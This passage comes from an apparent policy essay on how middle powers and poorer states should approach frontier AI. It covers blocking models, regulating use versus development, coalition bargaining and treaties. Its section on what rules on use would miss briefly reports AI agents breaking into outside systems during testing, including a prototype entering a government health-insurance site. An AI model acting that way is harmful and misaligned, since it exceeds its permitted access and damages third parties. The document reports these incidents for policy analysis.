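A government that blocks a model, or drives its developer away, may deprive people of help they can't easily get elsewhere. In Nigeria's Edo State, World Bank researchers studied a six-week after-school programme in 2024 in which secondary pupils used Microsoft's Copilot with guidance from teachers. Participants scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than pupils who did not take part, a gain the researchers compared to one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. Participants also got extra lessons, so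 the chatbot may not account for the whole gain.

In Nairobi, the clinic chain Penda Health tested an assistant, built on an OpenAI model, that warned staff about possible mistakes. Over nearly 40,000 patient visits, clinicians with the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI helped run the study and had an interest in the result. Still, if OpenAI left Kenya over a dispute about paperwork, patients could suffer while the company lost little revenue.

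The benefits are not guaranteed. In an earlier experiment, Kenyan small-business owners who got advice from an AI assistant did no better on average. Owners who were already doing well gained, while those who were struggling did worse, apparently because they asked about harder problems and followed poor advice.

A long block can also cost the country's economy much more than the regulated company earns. Nigeria suspended Twitter for seven months from June 2021. The monitoring group NetBlocks put the cost to the economy at about $250,000 an hour, which comes to $1.3 billion over the period. That estimate comes from a simple formula and may be far too high, since many Nigerians used other networks or got around the block.

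The harm from blocking a model depends mainly on what people can use instead. Indonesians still had ChatGPT and Gemini during the 22 days without Grok, so the government could wait for X's answer. A clinic that has built its software around one model could need weeks to move to another and check that the new one gives safe advice. A regulator could avoid that disruption by ordering the developer to disable a dangerous function while leaving the medical service running.

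## Should non-producing states try to shape development, or concentrate on use?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that richer countries without a frontier developer should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies build their models, and should instead prepare for the models' arrival. Similar reasoning may apply to poorer countries. A clinic in Nairobi, for example, may gain more from reliable access to a good model than from a law that OpenAI can ignore. The main objection is that some dangers arise before anyone outside the company uses a model, when rules on use can't help.

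### The case against regulating development

Leicht is writing for campaigners who work on AI safety in middle powers. He counts most conditions of sale as attempts to regulate development, because developers can't practically build a separate model for each market. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. National law can't bind foreign developers for long. They will put up with cheap duties, but when a duty becomes a burden they can turn to the US government for help.
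2. Treaties can't bind them either. The UN has no power over a subject if a major power objects, and no American government would let other countries decide its AI policy.
3. Success is getting less likely. The EU's data-protection law took hold because officials settled it before politicians paid much attention, and AI now gets too much attention for that.
4. Failed attempts do harm. Opponents in the United States can dismiss safety rules as European, and ministers elsewhere stop trusting advisers who would spend the country's influence on a global cause.
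5. The same people and money would achieve more on use, for example by building defences against misuse and protecting the economy.

The EU's record can't yet settle the claim about national law. Leicht accepts that the safety chapter of the Code of Practice is an effective tool, but doubts that the Commission could enforce anything costly. The Commission hasn't tried. American pressure didn't stop it from asking questions in the first months, but that doesn't show whether it could do more.

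His argument about treaties is stronger. He credits the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI with being honest about what their plan would need to succeed. As he describes it, middle powers would pressure the United States by threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Any one of these powers could gain a great deal by abandoning the others.

The claim about credibility has the least support. Leicht cites no polls, and he treats rules on development as a sacrifice that a state makes for the rest of the world. That doesn't describe Australia, which promised binding rules after a prototype broke into the government's own health-insurance website.

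### What Leicht and Ball would do instead

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can still lead in adapting their governments and economies to frontier AI. They set middle powers four tasks: guarantee access to imported models, reform the public sector, find a valuable place in the AI economy, and support citizens when income moves from workers to the owners of AI abroad.

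Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, explains how access might work. A government would sign long-term agreements with major developers, covering its own use and setting terms for contracts with local companies. Ordinary subscriptions offer little protection, since a developer can change its prices or withdraw a model. He distinguishes three dangers:

| Danger | Protection he recommends |
|---|---|
| A developer raises prices or keeps back its best version | Software and data centres that work with several developers' models |
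| Suppliers cut back service, for example when computing power is short | Providers in several countries, and some computing power at home |
| The exporting country ends access | Secure domestic systems for national security, and a weaker model from an ally as a fallback |

Forethought, a research organisation, adds that governments could host data centres in return for guaranteed access, or buy large stakes in developers that list on the stock market. However, Chatham House warns that a country aligned with one AI superpower is vulnerable if relations worsen, and may have to adopt that superpower's standards.

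Most non-producing states could concentrate on use with little change to their laws. Schwab and colleagues observe that most of the states they surveyed already regulate use rather than development. The practical dispute is therefore about the EU, South Korea, Australia and the few countries that might follow them.

### What rules on use would miss

Rules on use do not cover harm that occurs during development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test, and the agent that entered the Medicare site ran on a prototype. No hospital or bank had deployed either system, so rules on how hospitals and banks use AI could not have helped. Such rules also do nothing to stop a thief from copying a model's weights before release.

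Leicht would answer that states should strengthen their defences, and a better-protected Medicare site might have kept the agent out. But defenders need to know what new models can do, and the developer learns this first. If a power company hears before a model is released that it can break into the company's control system, the company may have months to repair the system. If it hears only on the day of release, attackers can start before the repairs are done. Early notice and test results are therefore the most useful things a state can ask for during development, and providing them puts little burden on the developer.

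Under the EU's rules, the Commission has already questioned more than 30 providers and received OpenAI's report on the wiki in Graz. Leicht doubts that the rules add much to California's Senate Bill 53. He may be right about what they add for American officials, but no European official is known to receive California's confidential summaries. There is no public evidence that any answer to the Commission led a company to change a model, and other governments have seen little of what the Commission learned.

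Another reply is that a state can lose access however cautiously it behaves. Leicht himself makes this point in *The Moonshot* (2026), arguing that Washington shut down Fable 5 for domestic reasons and barely considered its allies, and that no economic tie truly binds such an administration.

If a state can lose access to the best models even without regulating, the cost of regulating is only the extra risk it creates. Suppose a year without those models would cost a country $10 billion. If the chance of losing them is 10 percent without a rule on development and 13 percent with one, the rule has an expected cost of $300 million. A harsh rule might raise the risk much more. So far there is little sign that regulating makes a state lose access, though the evidence here is only two cases, too few to establish a pattern. Anthropic gave ENISA a model in September, after the Commission gained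 its power to impose fines, but withheld a newer one from the British institute, which has no such power.

### Five states and an offer of early access

States might share the risk by acting together, but a developer can try to divide them. The developer in the earlier example has revenue of $68 billion and keeps half of it after the direct cost of serving customers. Suppose five states each provide 4 percent of that revenue, so the developer earns $1.36 billion in profit from each and $6.8 billion from all five. The states agree to exclude its models unless it lets their institutes test each one before release and fixes the problems they find. Complying would cost the developer $6 billion a year, mostly through delays.

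If all five states hold firm, the developer complies, because leaving would cost it $6.8 billion. If one state drops out, the developer would lose only $5.44 billion by leaving the other four, so it refuses to comply.

Now suppose the tests are worth $500 million a year to each state. The developer privately offers one state new models three months early, which would bring that state's companies $700 million. That state gains $200 million by accepting. The other four lose $500 million each, and more if they carry out their threat and go without the models. A state that expects another to accept has even more reason to accept first.

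Each of the five states could pay $300 million into a fund and forfeit it if they left the agreement. A state that left would then gain $400 million, less than the $500 million it would gain by staying. But the developer would save up to $6 billion if the agreement collapsed, so it could offer a state more to leave.

The states would do better to ask for less than they could get. If the tests cost the developer $4 billion, any three states can still threaten it with a loss of $4.08 billion. The developer would have to win over three governments instead of one, and would find it harder to keep its offers secret.

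### Ways of acting together

| Proposal | Who would do what | What could hold it together |
|---|---|---|
| Shared purchasing conditions | Ministries put the same clauses in their AI contracts | A state that drops the clauses loses access to other members' contracts |
| Common testing and incident reports | Institutes divide up the tests, and governments send incidents to the AI Office | Leaving brings little benefit |
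| Pooled supply-chain leverage | Governments decide together when to refuse exports | Each member needs the others' parts |
| Technology Stability Board | An international body evaluates models before release | American membership, or national laws that require its tests |
| Joint frontier model | Governments finance one company | Money that members can't take back |

Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency* proposes binding, reciprocal public purchasing, mainly to support industry. Governments would become reliable early customers for one another's companies, giving those companies revenue and operating data. Governments could use the same agreement to require every supplier to share test results and report incidents promptly. But if ministries make up a tenth of the market in the five example states, they account for only 2 percent of the developer's revenue. That may be enough to get the developer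 to hand over documents, but not to change how it trains a model.

Sharing the testing would reduce each member's work. A small institute could specialise in one danger, such as cyberattacks, and use its partners' results for the rest. Governments could send incident reports to the AI Office, which can demand answers from developers and fine those that refuse. A report from Kenya or Australia might show that an incident in Europe was part of a pattern. In return, those countries would want to know what the Office found. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, but only under a confidentiality agreement, so partners should negotiate one before the next emergency.

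In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) favours supply-chain coalitions between small groups of countries with complementary strengths. Liu's example is optical components for advanced AI chips, for which French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each supply a different part. Such a group spreads leverage evenly and may deter threats against its members. The other members couldn't easily use it against American developers, because the United States is a member. A coalition without the United States would have to agree in advance who would compensate ASML or a Korean memory maker for lost sales.

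#### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In September 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested a body modelled on the Financial Stability Board (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it would evaluate AI models before release.

The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the main financial centres. Its decisions are not legally binding, but members review one another's progress and apply the agreed standards through their own laws. The board can influence American banks because American regulators sit on it and can make its standards binding.

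Even if the United States joined a technology board, the board would need a US law to make testing compulsory. Without the United States, it could test models only if developers consented or member states made its tests a condition of sale. Developers have some interest in talking to such bodies. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic reportedly agreed in May to brief the Financial Stability Board after announcing Mythos.

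The proposal has advanced slowly. When asked in September whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). Carney met Xi Jinping on 17 November, and in its account of the meeting Canada promised closer cooperation but named no mechanism or timetable, as EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) notes. On 3 December Solomon again said the need for the board was urgent, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026). Canada does not appear to have published a charter, a budget or a list of members.

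### A jointly built frontier model

Middle powers could also pool their resources and become producers, though they would start far behind. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, puts the combined computing power of the G7 countries other than the United States at the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about a fourteenth of the American figure. The paper's online summary, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, still says existing, planned and achievable capacity could likely produce a frontier model within a few years, though keeping up would probably take much more investment.

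Leicht's estimate in *The Moonshot* is about $500 billion over four years. He stresses that the figures are rough.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit public opposition, such as help with electricity bills | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented and repurposed computing power until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
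| Energy and power grids | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign coding agents | $3 billion |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion, though some are rough estimates. For example, Leicht budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at his top salary of $8 million a year they would cost $4.8 billion over four years. Errors of that size hardly affect the total. The price of chips and data centres affects it much more, and he says his figures for those could be off by a lot.

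He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders, with Britain, Japan and South Korea invited to join. Spread over four years, the cost would be roughly half a percent of the three founders' combined yearly output. A private-style company would build the model, and each government would appoint a senior official to deal with the company. To discourage withdrawal, members would commit most of their money and infrastructure at the start and lose their shares if they left early.

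The project would depend on American chips. If the United States blocked them, members would restrict lithography machines and other supplies that American companies need. Leicht hopes that Nvidia, which wants many customers and depends on those supplies, would then lobby for the project. He admits this is very risky. The United States could also offer one member data centres and exemptions from export controls, much as the developer offers early access in the five-state example.

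In his June interview with Reed, Leicht expected the project's cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would put it near $600 billion by now. He doubts that any treasury would agree to pay. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj praises the essay but worries that it could become an argument for doing nothing.

Leicht rejects a cheaper version. He argues that a model a few months behind won't protect anyone if the United States withholds its best models, and that importing is cheaper if it doesn't. That standard is too strict for ordinary work, and he himself recommends a weaker model as an emergency fallback. His case is stronger for the most dangerous cyberattacks.

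Even if the coalition succeeded, it would control only one developer, and it would add another competitor to a race that many safety advocates want to slow.

### What treaties, summits and testing networks have delivered

International bodies have produced more shared knowledge than binding rules. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that governments kept control of negotiations up to mid-2025 but mostly made commitments with no legal force, though a 2023 review by Maas and Villalobos, which Natorski cites, had already mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions.

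Ten members, including the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya, launched a network of national testing institutes in November 2024. In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results, which matters when one country relies on another's tests. They didn't need Meta's permission because Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, but the network can't make a company hand over a closed one. Chatham House says the network was not designed for political action, and recommends using it to share warnings and to support teams that respond to cyberattacks across borders.

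The Council of Europe's AI convention binds states that ratify it, but it covers little of AI development. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, and lets each state decide how to deal with risks from other companies. It exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state could argue that the exemption doesn't cover a test that breaks into health records. The United States signed the convention in 2024, but signing alone doesn't oblige it to apply the rules, and China took no part in the negotiations.

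The best counterexample to Leicht's pessimism is the Seoul summit of May 2024, which South Korea and Britain hosted. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below set limits. Two non-producing states had helped obtain a promise about development from companies in both producing states. But the companies chose their own limits, no court could enforce the promise, and some of them already had such frameworks. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

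### Global rules after the US–China talks and the midterms

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI safety without the rest of the world. After their May 2026 summit in Beijing, they said they would reopen a government dialogue paused since 2024, according to Chatham House. In September they rejected regulation, but the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). In Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two sides had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

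An incident channel between the US and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, which would benefit everyone. But none of the public terms of their talks requires either government to warn a third country when an AI agent has attacked its hospitals or power grid. Other states would have to arrange such warnings themselves. Chatham House suggests that Switzerland, Singapore and Britain could host informal channels for use in a crisis, especially if the US–China meetings stall.

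At the G7 summit in June, the heads of two American companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposed a narrower, US-led alliance to set AI rules. Canada supported the idea, but the summit produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Members might get earlier access and some influence over testing, but countries outside the alliance, including most middle-income states, would get neither. At the UN in September, Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight, while the United States rejected regulation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

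The EU has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI since Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November's midterm elections. Voter surveys suggest that concerns about AI and data centres contributed to the result. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, officials hope that a weakened Trump and public anger at technology companies will make a deal easier. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees the new Congress as a possible partner for talks on global rules, but expects the talks to be slow. Virkkunen is pursuing them through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

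The election changes American foreign policy less than it might change domestic policy. Trump still conducts foreign policy and can veto bills, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. Leicht also doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome European regulation of American AI companies. Congress would find it easier to justify an American law that made developers test their models and report incidents. Such a law could also protect people in other countries, whose governments could support it by giving Congress evidence of the harm American models have done abroad.
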